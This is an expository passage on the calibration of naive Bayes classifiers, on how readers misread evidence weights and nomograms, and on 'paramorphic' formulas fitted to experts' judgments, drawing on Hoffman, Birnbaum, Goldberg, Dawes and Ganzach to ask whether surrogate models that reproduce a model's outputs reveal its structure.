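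Dependence between features can also make naive Bayes too cautious, as in the earlier conjunction example, where it gave 75 percent to a case that was certain. Overconfidence is more typical because features tend to be positively correlated, which pushes most scores too close to 0 or 1 (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001, *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*).

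### Calibration in practice

Zadrozny and Elkan measured the effect of this using records from a charity deciding which past donors to write to again. Each letter cost $0.68, so writing to someone paid off if the probability of a gift times its expected size was at least $0.68. For an expected gift of $15, the cut-off is a probability of 4.5 percent. About 5 percent of people gave, so many decisions depended on small differences between low probabilities, and writing only to people who were more likely to give than not would have meant writing to almost nobody.

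They trained naive Bayes on seven features of 95,412 people and tested it on another 96,367.

| Probability of a gift | Squared error on test data | Profit on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, uncorrected | 0.10111 | $9,531 |
| Naive Bayes, recalibrated | 0.09528 | $14,642 |
| Average rate for everyone | 0.09602 | $12,252 |
| Zero for everyone | 0.10113 | $0 |
| 100 percent for everyone | 1.89886 | $10,560 |

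The uncorrected probabilities had almost the same squared error as assuming that nobody would give. Using them to choose whom to write to also earned less than writing to everyone. Yet naive Bayes ranked people very well, with far more than a proportional share of donors among those it scored highest.

The recalibration in the second row used binning. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the training cases by score, divided them into ten equal-sized groups, and replaced each score with the fraction of people in its group who had donated. This changes the probabilities but keeps the groups in the same order. That change alone raised the profit by about $5,100.

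Results from a single training and test set could be a fluke, so they repeated the comparison on data from another prediction contest. The uncorrected probabilities had a squared error of 0.134 there, worse than the 0.112 from predicting the average rate for everyone. Binning reduced the error to 0.107, the lowest of any method they tried.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, tested ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, with 4,000 training cases each. They sorted the predicted probabilities into ten 10-percentage-point bands and compared the average prediction in each band with the fraction of cases that were positive. Naive Bayes pushed its predictions too close to 0 and 1, while boosted trees bunched theirs too close to the middle. Logistic regression was well calibrated without any correction.

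The problem persists in newer software. A guide from tidymodels, a collection of packages for the programming language R, uses a naive Bayes model to classify images of cells. The model gives almost no cell a moderate probability, and the guide describes the model's errors as "confidently incorrect".

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested two standard corrections. Both need labelled cases not used in training, because a model's scores on its training cases make it look better than it is.

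Platt scaling converts each score $f$ into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

$$P(+\mid f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{Af+B}}$$

An analyst runs the trained model on the held-out cases, then chooses the values of $A$ and $B$ that make the observed classes most probable. To avoid overfitting a small set, the method replaces the targets 1 and 0 with $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ and $1/(N_-+2)$, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. The fitted curve then converts new scores into probabilities.

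If $f$ is the log-odds from naive Bayes, the corrected log-odds are $-Af-B$. In the example with ten copies, setting $A=-0.1$ and $B=0$ divides the log-odds by ten and brings the 98 percent back to exactly 60 percent.

Isotonic regression drops the S-shaped curve and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. A common way to fit it works as follows:

1. Sort the held-out cases by score, and give each positive case the value 1 and each negative case the value 0.
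2. Wherever a case or group has a value at least as high as the next one up, merge the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat until the values rise from each group to the next.
4. Give a new case the value of the group that its score falls into.

Suppose five cases, ordered from lowest score to highest, have the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third values are out of order, so both are replaced by their average, ½, which gives 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.

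Isotonic regression suits naive Bayes better than Platt scaling does. When Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana plotted the actual fraction of positives against the naive Bayes prediction, the curve was steep at both ends and flat in the middle, the reverse of the curve Platt scaling fits. But isotonic regression is more flexible, so it fits noise more easily. They varied the number of held-out cases from 32 to 8,192 and found that Platt scaling did better with fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the learning method. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good.

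A fixed formula is therefore safer for smaller samples, but it has to suit the scores. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, showed that naive Bayes scores are often so skewed that Platt-style calibration makes the probabilities worse. Their alternative also uses a fixed formula, but it can fit skewed scores.

Recalibration greatly improved naive Bayes's probabilities in Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's comparison, but didn't fully correct them. After recalibration, the best probabilities came from boosted trees, random forests (averages of many varied decision trees) and support vector machines.

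### Right probabilities from wrong weights

In normal use, binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression never move a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one, although they may produce ties. They adjust only the final score. The evidence weights behind it stay the same or, with Platt scaling on the log-odds, all change by the same factor. In the example with ten copies, the corrected model gives the exact probability but still presents one piece of evidence as ten separate pieces.

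The example with A, B and C shows how complete the mismatch can be. Suppose that when A is absent, the probability of + is 20 percent instead of 80, and likewise for C. With enough data, isotonic regression gives these results:

| A and its copy B | C | Naive Bayes | Naive Bayes after isotonic regression | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 98.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Present | Absent | 80% | 50% | 50% |
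| Absent | Present | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Absent | Absent | 1.5% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Every corrected probability is exactly right, but the weights still count A and B as twice as much evidence as C. In the second row, the weights add up to clear evidence for +, although the corrected probability is 50 percent.

Now suppose the target model is a program that uses only A and C and gives the true probabilities. The recalibrated naive Bayes model is then a surrogate with perfect fidelity on all the data, in probabilities as well as classes. But the two models respond differently to a change in B. If someone starts with a case where all three features are present and changes only B, the target stays at 94.1 percent while the surrogate drops to 50 percent.

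Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a model has the right structure. It doesn't even require the probabilities for individual cases to be right. Suppose A is weaker than C, so that the probability of + is 70 percent with A and 30 percent without it, but still 80 percent with C and 20 percent without it. Naive Bayes gives 58 percent to a case with A but not C, and 42 percent to a case with C but not A. The true figures are 37 and 63 percent, so naive Bayes ranks the cases in the wrong order, and no monotone correction can swap them. Isotonic regression merges them and gives both 50 percent. The two kinds of case are equally common, so half of the merged group is positive and the model is perfectly calibrated, although it is 13 points off for everyone in that group. In the charity data, giving every person the average rate would also be calibrated, even though it uses no features.

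Recalibration can also remove a useful warning. When a naive Bayes model is badly overconfident, an analyst has reason to suspect that its features overlap. Recalibration corrects the overconfidence but not the double counting, so a reader has less reason to question the weights.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression has the same additive form as naive Bayes, but it chooses all its weights together, so as to make the observed classes as probable as possible. For the basic version, without any penalty on large weights, the best fit satisfies one equation per feature:

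$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_{ij} = 0$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if case $i$ is positive and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is its predicted probability, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the case has feature $j$. The equation means that among the training cases with any given feature, the predicted probabilities add up to the actual number of positives. If only 60 percent of those cases are positive, ten copies of the feature can't push their average prediction to 98 percent. The guarantee holds for each feature separately, but not for each combination of features.

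In 2001, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared naive Bayes with logistic regression, which fits its weights together. They found that logistic regression has the lower error once data are plentiful, but that naive Bayes can level off at its own, higher error with fewer examples. So naive Bayes may be more accurate on a small medical data set, though its weights are no less prone to double counting there.

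Logistic regression gets the total right in the example with A, B and C, but it cannot determine how to divide the credit between A and B. A logistic weight measures the difference between having a feature and lacking it. Having both A and its copy B, instead of neither, moves the odds of + from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so their weights must add up to log 16, or about 2.77. The data fit equally well if A gets all of it, B gets all of it, or A gets 4 and B gets −1.23. Many programs add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which splits the credit evenly. This even split is a convention for choosing among equally good fits, so it is not evidence of which feature a target model uses.

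Three logistic surrogates that split weight differently between A and B can make identical predictions on the original data but different ones when someone changes B alone. If the target uses only A and C, the surrogate that puts all of that weight on A correctly keeps its predicted probability at 94 percent. The probability falls to 80 percent with an even split and to 50 percent with all the weight on B.

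A logistic weight of zero is also easy to misread. Suppose B is a noisy second reading of A that adds no information once A is known. Logistic regression gives B a weight near zero, which is correct as a measure of what B adds to the other features. Naive Bayes gives B a positive weight, which is also correct, because it measures what B would contribute if it were the only feature known. Someone who saw only the logistic weight might stop recording B, and then have nothing to fall back on when A was missing.

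### Why doctors liked the explanations

Much of the case for naive Bayes as an explanation tool comes from medical work in Ljubljana. Kononenko (2018), in *Early Machine Learning Research in Ljubljana*, recalls a data set from the 1980s on 339 cancer patients, used to predict which of 22 sites in the body the tumour had started in. Doctors given only the information in the data set were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a decision-tree program and 50 percent for naive Bayes. The researchers had at first preferred the tree because they thought it was easier to understand.

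They then found a way to present a naive Bayes decision as a sum. For a class $C$ and a feature value $V_i$, the contribution in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(C\mid V_i)}{P(C)},$$

so a finding that doubles the probability of a diagnosis contributes one bit in favour of it. According to Kononenko, doctors found this clearer than the trees and said that they too add up the evidence for and against a diagnosis. An earlier review, Kononenko's *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis* (2001), rates the explanations from naive Bayes "very good", those from two of the decision-tree programs "good" and those from neural networks "poor".

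The evidence behind these ratings is informal. Kononenko describes long discussions with physicians, and one of the more detailed accounts rests on a single doctor. *Induction of decision trees and Bayesian classification applied to diagnosis of sport injuries* (Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues, 1997) used 118 patient records with 49 features and 30 groups of diagnoses, 11 of which had only one example. The best version of naive Bayes was right 69 percent of the time, and the best decision tree 63 percent. The expert physician liked the sums of evidence and felt they were close to how doctors diagnose.

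This is evidence of plausibility, meaning that an explanation convinces people, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness. The doctor's comments are also about how doctors reason, and a separate test would be needed to show whether doctors really add up evidence this way.

Naive Bayes looks more thorough than a decision tree partly because it cannot detect when a finding is redundant. The physician complained that the trees used too few features and so seemed to ignore important information about the patient, whereas naive Bayes used everything. But once a tree has split on A, splitting on an exact copy of A gains nothing, so the tree leaves the copy out.

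Kononenko replies that medical data may involve little double counting, because doctors try to define features that are independent within each diagnosis. In the sports-injury study, a version of naive Bayes that merged dependent feature values scored only 59 percent, and Zelič and colleagues took this as a sign that the features were fairly independent. That inference is weak because merging values leaves fewer examples for each estimate. With only 118 records, this can lower accuracy even if the dependence is real. Domingos and Pazzani measured dependence directly in several medical data sets. They found that 54 percent of features depended noticeably on at least one other in the heart disease data, 58 percent in hepatitis, 63 percent in diabetes and 67 percent in breast cancer.

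### What a reader of the weights might wrongly conclude

A nomogram turns these sums into a chart. Each feature has a horizontal scale with its values marked at their evidence weights. The user adds up the points for a patient's values and reads the probability off a final scale. Demšar, Zupan and colleagues (1999) proposed one in *Naive Bayesian-based nomogram for prediction of prostate cancer recurrence*, and the data-analysis program Orange still includes a nomogram for naive Bayes and logistic regression.

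Možina and colleagues write that a naive Bayes model can give "valuable insight into the structure of the training data", and the description in Orange's *Nomogram* contains nearly the same claim. The claim is true of one feature at a time, but a nomogram for naive Bayes does not show how the features depend on each other, which is the part of the structure that the model gets wrong. Two long scales look the same whether they represent two separate reasons or the same reason twice. Recalibrating the model would only change the labels on the final scale.

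The nomograms of Možina and colleagues can also display confidence intervals, but these don't guard against double counting. The intervals reflect the limited number of cases behind each weight, so they narrow as the data grow, even though the double counting remains.

Students learn to read importance off these charts. An exercise from the University of Ljubljana, *Nomograms for Linear Models*, has them build a naive Bayes model on human development data and identify the features most important for deciding whether a country is in Europe. Measures of human development tend to rise together, since richer countries usually have longer schooling and longer lives, so several can rank near the top even though each adds little information to the others. Removing one of these "important" features might hardly change the model's predictions, or might even improve them, though a student might expect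 them to get worse.

Kononenko's 2001 review prints a real explanation for a patient with a broken hip. The model was a version of naive Bayes that merges some dependent values, and it correctly predicted recovery without complications. These were the largest entries, along with a second classification of the fracture:

| Finding | Bits for (+) or against (−) "no complications" |
|---|---|
| Joint replacement together with anticoagulants | +0.63 |
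| State of health before injury: "other" | +0.52 |
| More than ten days between injury and operation | +0.42 |
| Preventive antibiotics | −0.32 |
| Fracture of Garden type III | −0.30 |
| Fracture of Pauwels type III | −0.14 |

The Garden and Pauwels types are two ways of classifying the same fracture. If they overlap, the model has counted the same bad sign twice. It merged joint replacement with anticoagulants but kept the two fracture classifications separate, and the list doesn't show whether that was right.

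A reader could make a more dangerous mistake with the entries for treatment, concluding that antibiotics cause complications or that surgeons should wait ten days before operating. The weights only show which patients did well. Doctors may have given antibiotics to patients they were already worried about, just as hospitals gave asthmatic patients with pneumonia more intensive care.

Even the total for a single class isn't a probability. In the example with A and C, each feature raises the probability of + from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6, and applying both factors to 0.5 gives 1.28. Similarly, all 15 entries in the full list add up to about +0.98 bits, but that doesn't mean the findings roughly doubled the patient's chance of an uncomplicated recovery. To get a probability, one has to work out the total for every class and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.

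The weights in the display are exactly what naive Bayes adds up, so they describe its calculation faithfully even when readers misinterpret them in these ways. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2018) extended nomograms to models whose structure is unknown, and showed that for an additive model their chart matches the one an analyst would draw from the formula. Applied to naive Bayes, such a chart would correctly reproduce every double-counted weight, but it would mislead a doctor who took it as a description of the patient.

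## Does a formula that predicts an expert's judgments show how the expert thinks?

The doctors in Ljubljana who liked naive Bayes said that they, too, add up the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Psychologists had long had a way to examine such claims. They had an expert rate cases described only by numbers, then fitted a formula to the ratings. The expert is the target model and the formula is the surrogate. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who suggested using linear formulas to work out what corn judges had in mind.

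### Fitting a formula to a judge

The usual formula is a weighted sum. If each case has scores $X_1, \dots, X_k$ on $k$ pieces of information, or cues, the predicted rating is

$$J' = A_0 + A_1X_1 + \dots + A_kX_k.$$

The analyst chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. The multiple correlation, $R$, is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, and it equals 1 when the formula reproduces the judge's ratings exactly. It measures the formula's fidelity to the judge, since it is calculated without the true answers.

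*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) reports on two judges who each rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores per person. A formula predicting each judge's ratings from those scores reached an $R$ of .948 for the first judge and .829 for the second. Both judges rated the same people again several days later, and each judge's two sets of ratings correlated .876 and .836, respectively. No formula can predict random inconsistency, so the ceiling on $R$ is the square root of these correlations, or about .94 for the first judge and .91 for the second. The formula therefore accounted for all the consistent variation in the first judge's ratings and all but about 18 percent of it in the second's.

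Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine scores according to how much each had mattered. The second judge's points agreed closely with the formula's weights, but the first judge's points differed substantially from them on three of the scores. The formula therefore predicted the first judge's judgments almost perfectly, even though its weights contradicted that judge's own account of what mattered. Either the weights or the account could be wrong about how the judge reasoned, and a high $R$ doesn't show which.

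It is also hard to infer a cue's importance from its regression weight. Hoffman gives an example where two cues correlate .707, and the ratings correlate .4 with the first cue and not at all with the second. Regression gives the first cue a weight of .8 and the second a weight of −.566. Hoffman objects that an analyst could add cues the judge never saw, and some might get similarly sizeable weights. He instead proposes a "relative weight", which is the regression weight times the cue's correlation with the ratings, divided by $R^2$. In his example, the second cue's relative weight is zero.

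But this correction can hide a cue that the judge does use. Suppose a judge rates ability from a vocabulary score and deliberately marks people down for their years of schooling. With both on a standard scale, the judge subtracts 0.707 points for each point of schooling. If the judge is somewhat inconsistent, the ratings can have exactly the correlations in Hoffman's example. The relative weight of schooling is then zero, even though the judge used it in every rating.

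People often describe their own judgment as more complicated than a weighted sum. Hoffman's "Psychologist D" rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and explained the method in an interview. For a high rating, D wanted at least two of exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality to be well above average, and abasement to be average or low. The other four scores worked in pairs. The change and affiliation scores, for example, mattered only if both were very high or both very low.

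Hoffman turned this account into a formula with six terms, made up of four single scores and the products of two pairs. He transformed the scores so that those near the average counted for little. The formula predicted D's ratings with an $R$ of .88, while a plain weighted sum reached .91. Hoffman remarks that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, but he warns against reforming clinical psychology based on a sample of one.

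The comparison tests only one way of turning D's account into a formula. D said that the rating should fall if deference and succorance (a wish for help from others) were both extremely high, and rise if both were extremely low. If the analyst measures scores from the average, the product of the two is large and positive in both cases, so it can't lower the rating in one and raise it in the other. A formula based on D's description could therefore predict the ratings badly even if the description is accurate.

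Some later studies test each regression weight for statistical significance and conclude that the judge ignored any cue whose weight is not significant. Beckstead, in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, calls this practice dubious because it overlooks false negatives. A study with too few cases can easily miss a cue that the judge uses, and a judge who truthfully claims to have used it will then appear to lack self-knowledge.

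### The same ratings by another route

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but optical tests show that their crystals have different structures. Similarly, a formula for someone's judgments can be correct without showing how the judge arrives at the ratings.

His mathematical example uses two formulas:

$$J' = X + Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad J' = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}.$$

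The expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$, so whenever $X + Y$ isn't negative, both formulas give the same rating, respond the same way to every change, and differ only in their steps. The first takes a single addition, while the second takes squaring, multiplying, adding and finding a root. If scores are measured from the average, though, $X + Y$ might be −3, and the second formula would then give +3. Someone who tested the judge only on above-average people wouldn't see this difference.

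Hoffman concluded that even perfect prediction would not show that researchers had discovered the mental process. He didn't regard this as a failing, and held that a model need not "bear any semblance of some 'actual' state of affairs" to be good science. By "mental process" he meant only the relation between the information and the ratings. In that sense, a formula that predicts the judge's ratings describes the process by definition, so calling it a description of the process doesn't show what steps the judge took.

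Hoffman called such a formula "paramorphic" and claimed that nobody knows how accurately it represents what the judge does, so some judges may really be adding up weighted cues. Dawes later gave the term a stronger meaning, that judges do not compute a weighted average, although such an average can simulate their judgments.

### When the wrong formula fits better

A fitted formula can also misdescribe how the judge responds to changes, and its correlation with the ratings may not reveal the error. Around 1970, researchers compared formulas by fitting each one to a person's ratings and preferring the one with the higher correlation. In one study, a multiplicative formula had the higher correlation for 32 of 37 people who rated hypothetical jobs. In another, the linear formula did for all 29 clinicians who judged psychiatric patients. *The Devil Rides Again* (Birnbaum, 1973) uses two invented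 data sets to show that the wrong formula can have the higher correlation even when the ratings contain no error.

The first set might be ratings of neuroticism based on two test scores:

| Second score | First score: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| 3 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

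These ratings are exactly multiplicative, because every one of them satisfies

$$Y - 30 = (X_1 - 6)(4 - X_2).$$

Yet the linear formula $Y = a + bX_1 + cX_2$ correlates .930 with them, while the multiplicative formula that researchers were using, $Y = aX_1^bX_2^c$, correlates only .899.

The best linear fit is $Y = 15 + 2X_1 + 1.5X_2$. For a person with a first score of 8, it predicts that raising the second score from 1 to 3 will add 3 points to the rating, but in the table the rating drops by 4. Although the formula has high fidelity, it gets the direction of the second score's effect wrong for this person.

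In the second set, both cues take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The lowest rating is 14, and each doubling of either cue adds one point:

$$Y = 14 + \log_2 X_1 + \log_2 X_2.$$

The two cues' effects add, so an additive formula is correct. But the multiplicative formula correlates more strongly with the ratings (.998) than the linear formula does (.933). If the researchers had compared rankings instead, the multiplicative formula would have matched perfectly.

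Both mistakes come from assuming that the judge's scales match the printed ones. In the linear formula, going from 8 to 16 matters eight times as much as going from 1 to 2, but this judge treats the two steps as equal. The multiplicative formula uses the zero points of the printed scales, but the judge's zero points are different in the first data set, where the second score stops mattering when the first is 6, and the rating there is 30. When each cue is measured on the judge's own scale, the right kind of formula fits both data sets perfectly.

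A weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale it multiplies. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, points out that a cue can influence a judgment through its weight, its scale value, or both. For example, if someone cares a lot about salary up to a comfortable level and not at all beyond it, a regression on well-paid jobs may suggest that they don't care about salary.

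### What a plot of the ratings shows

Birnbaum recommends a method that doesn't depend on scale values fixed in advance. The researcher has the judge rate every combination of the cues (a factorial design), then draws one curve of ratings for each value of the second cue. Parallel curves mean that a change in one cue has the same effect whatever the other cue is, as an additive rule requires. In the first data set, the three curves are straight lines that all cross where the first score is 6. That pattern fits a multiplicative rule and excludes an additive one. In the second set, the curves bend but stay exactly parallel.

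In *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, Anderson (1977) states that the curves in such a plot will be parallel if the judge adds the cues, if equal steps on the rating scale stand for equal differences in the judge's impression, and if one cue doesn't change the meaning of another. Parallel curves support all three assumptions together, but two of them could fail in ways that cancel out. For example, a judge might multiply two impressions and report the result on a logarithmic scale. Since $\log XY = \log X + \log Y$, the plotted curves would still be parallel. Crossing curves are better evidence, because no relabelling of the ratings that keeps their order can make them parallel.

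Anderson fitted an additive formula to the data from each of five real experiments in which people judged simple physical stimuli. He estimated the scale values from the data so that the formula would fit as closely as possible.

| Task | Correlation with additive formula | Plot | Anderson's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loudness of four noises | .964 | Gap between curves shrank from 1.30 to 0.86 | Undecided |
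| Average greyness of two chips | .983 | Gap varied more than twofold | Averaging probably right, but bias from magnitude estimation (giving numbers in proportion to the impression) |
| Heaviness of cylinders of different sizes | .996 | Parallel except at one point | Additive rule acceptable |
| Grey halfway between two greys | .997 | Gap grew by 27 percent | Rule probably right, standard greyness scale uneven |
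| Length halfway between two lengths | .9997 | Slight, steady convergence | Rule probably wrong |

Anderson rejects only one rule, the one with the highest correlation. He had rescaled those ratings to make them as additive as possible, but a small, reliable departure from parallel remained.

High correlations are easy to get here because any sensible formula predicts low ratings for weak stimuli and high ratings for strong ones. In Anderson's analysis, $r^2$ is the share of the systematic variation that comes from the cues acting separately, and the remaining $1 - r^2$ comes from their interaction. In Birnbaum's first data set, the interaction makes up only 13.5 percent of the systematic variation, yet it reverses the effect of a cue. In a 1977 companion study, Anderson and James Shanteau found similarly high correlations for additive formulas, including in some cases where the curves crossed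 substantially.

Factorial plots often require researchers to invent cases, because real patients and job applicants don't come in every combination of scores. Some of the invented cases will look odd to an expert. Using only natural cases avoids this but can make the plot impossible to draw. Birnbaum adds that a reader could improve the fit of either formula by selecting combinations from his tables.

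Plots of a person's judgments also provide little evidence of the steps behind them. Someone who adds two impressions and someone who averages them with equal weights both produce parallel curves. A researcher can distinguish the two by changing how much information the person receives. Adding a moderately good reference to two excellent ones raises the total but lowers the average. The difference matters in practice because researchers in early studies of how people predict from several cues accepted additive regression because of large correlations. Birnbaum (1976) found in his own experiment that an averaging rule fit the data instead, with weights that depended on how well each cue predicted the outcome.

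### Formulas that outperform the experts they copy

A formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert, which may seem to show that it has captured the expert's method. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 patients on how likely they were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' real diagnoses, then compared the formula's ratings and the psychologist's with those diagnoses.

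The formula was more accurate than the clinician it came from in 86 percent of comparisons. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions had a correlation of .31. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of comparisons.

His explanation is that clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, while a formula gives the same case the same rating every time. The comparison comes down to two equations:

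$$\text{formula's accuracy} = G R_e,$$
$$\text{clinician's accuracy} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the clinician's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between their errors.

For the typical clinician, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. The formula's accuracy is therefore .68 × .46, or about .31. The clinician's accuracy is about .29, with about .24 from the first term and .05 from the second. The clinician loses .07 by departing from the formula but regains .05, because some of the departures reflect real knowledge that a weighted sum can't express. The formula discards that knowledge along with the noise, and is slightly more accurate as a result.

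Goldberg's results for the group support this interpretation. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians removes most of the noise, and the average correlated .35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to the average correlated only .33 with them.

Dawes also questions whether the formula succeeds because it has extracted the expert's sound principles. If it does, its weights should do better than arbitrary ones. He and Bernard Corrigan tested this by generating 10,000 formulas for each of five tasks, choosing the sign of each weight sensibly and its size at random. (Dawes had already reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that random formulas outperformed real judges.) The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

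| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

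Formulas fitted to experts' judgments beat the experts on all five tasks. Formulas with random weights did about as well overall as the fitted ones, and formulas with equal weights did better on every task. So most of the improvement over the experts comes from adding up the right cues consistently, with each one counting in the right direction. The improvement isn't evidence that a fitted formula has found what a particular expert considers important.

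Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rise and fall together. In Dawes's example, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ reverse the weights but still correlate .80 when $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated. If $X$ and $Y$ correlate .5, as test scores easily might, the two sums correlate .93. A formula that reverses a judge's priorities could therefore match the judge nearly as well as Hoffman's fitted formulas. This is an example of the wider problem that many models fit the same outputs.

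The ellipse task shows most clearly that a formula can be accurate but have the wrong structure, because the experimenters wrote the rule themselves. The value of an ellipse was $ij + jk + ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ stood for its size, shape and shade. Every term is a product, but a weighted sum still correlates .97 with the rule. If the levels run from 1 to 6 for two features and from 1 to 5 for the third, one extra step of $i$ adds between 2 and 11 points under the rule, depending on $j$ and $k$, while the best weighted sum always adds 6.5.

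Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77 percent of the officers did better than the formulas fitted to their judgments. Lewis Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas, 72 percent of the formulas did better than the officers. The result reversed because the scale values in the formulas changed, while the officers' judgments stayed the same. The choice of scale values also made the results misleading in the contests Birnbaum criticised.

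Fitted formulas also start after the expert has done much of the work. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' scores did. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. A formula fitted to the overall ratings would describe only the combining, not how a doctor recognises a sign of disease under the microscope.

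Goldberg himself says that researchers had used these formulas "probably somewhat inappropriately" to explain how clinicians combine cues. He adds that few people dispute that the formulas predict well.

### What the linear formula left out

Goldberg's formulas discarded real knowledge, but for years nobody could identify it. Researchers tested dozens of nonlinear rules that clinicians used with the MMPI and found almost none that improved on a weighted sum. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), Yoav Ganzach reanalysed Meehl's data and attributed the earlier failures to a lack of good nonlinear models. His nonlinear models fitted the clinicians' ratings better than the linear model did, and the patterns made psychological sense.

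The main idea is scatter, or how much a patient's scores on related scales differ from one another. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, defines it for a group of $q$ scales with average $F$ as

$$S_F = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{q}(X_k - F)^2}.$$

Suppose one patient scores 70 on both of two psychosis-related scales, and another scores 90 and 50. A linear formula with equal weights treats them alike. Their scatters are 0 and about 28, so Ganzach's model rates the second patient as more likely to be psychotic. This agrees with the psychiatric classification behind the data, in which one strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis. The same reasoning applies to the neurotic scales, where more scatter points towards neurosis.

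Ganzach then checked whether the clinicians' rule held for the patients. He added the two scatters to the best linear formula for the diagnoses, fitted the new formula to one set of patients and tested it on another. The correlation with the diagnoses rose from .44 to .46, and from .41 to .45 when he swapped the two sets. These gains are small, but clinicians who gave more weight to psychotic scatter also tended to have more knowledge beyond the linear formula, with a correlation of .57 across the 29 clinicians.

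Someone who cared only about prediction could reasonably ignore a gain of .02. But as a description of the clinicians, the linear formula missed a partly correct rule that they used. It also missed a mistake they made, another nonlinear pattern that Ganzach found in their ratings but not in the diagnoses.

Training seems to strengthen this way of judging. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, reports that experts, more than novices, give extra weight to the more pathological information. He attributes the difference to professional socialisation.

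Even so, a better fit doesn't show that clinicians work out how much the scores vary. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them, and half the gap is the scatter divided by $\sqrt{2}$. A clinician who looks only for the higher score will therefore give the same ratings as one who adds this fraction of the scatter to the average. Ganzach's formula describes the clinicians' responses better than the linear one, but it is still paramorphic in Hoffman's sense.

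Researchers can study the steps in an expert's judgment through process tracing, in which they record experts thinking aloud as they judge and turn the record into a sequence of rules. Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz argued in 1979 that this method and regression each capture some aspects of judgment, so researchers don't have to choose one as the true account. Regression over many cases can show how far a high score on one scale makes up for a low score on another, which an expert may be unable to put into numbers. A record of thinking aloud can show which scale the expert looked at first and whether the expert stopped there.

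Such a record might show whether a clinician picks out the highest score or compares all of them. But it is still the clinician's own account, which researchers have to interpret before they can test it. Psychologist D also gave a detailed account, and the formula Hoffman built from it predicted D's ratings slightly worse than a weighted sum did.

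## Why can different surrogates match the same model?

Different surrogates can match the same machine-learning model, just as different rules can produce the same clinician's ratings. Every fidelity test compares a surrogate with its target on some inputs and in some respect, so it cannot distinguish between surrogates that differ only on other inputs or in other respects.

### Looser and stricter tests

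Like naive Bayes, a surrogate can choose the right class even when its probabilities are badly wrong, and a test that counts only matching classes won't detect the error. If both models choose + when their score is above one half, they match whenever the two scores fall on the same side of one half. When the target gives every applicant either 5 or 95 percent, a surrogate could be more than 40 points off for every applicant and still have perfect fidelity.

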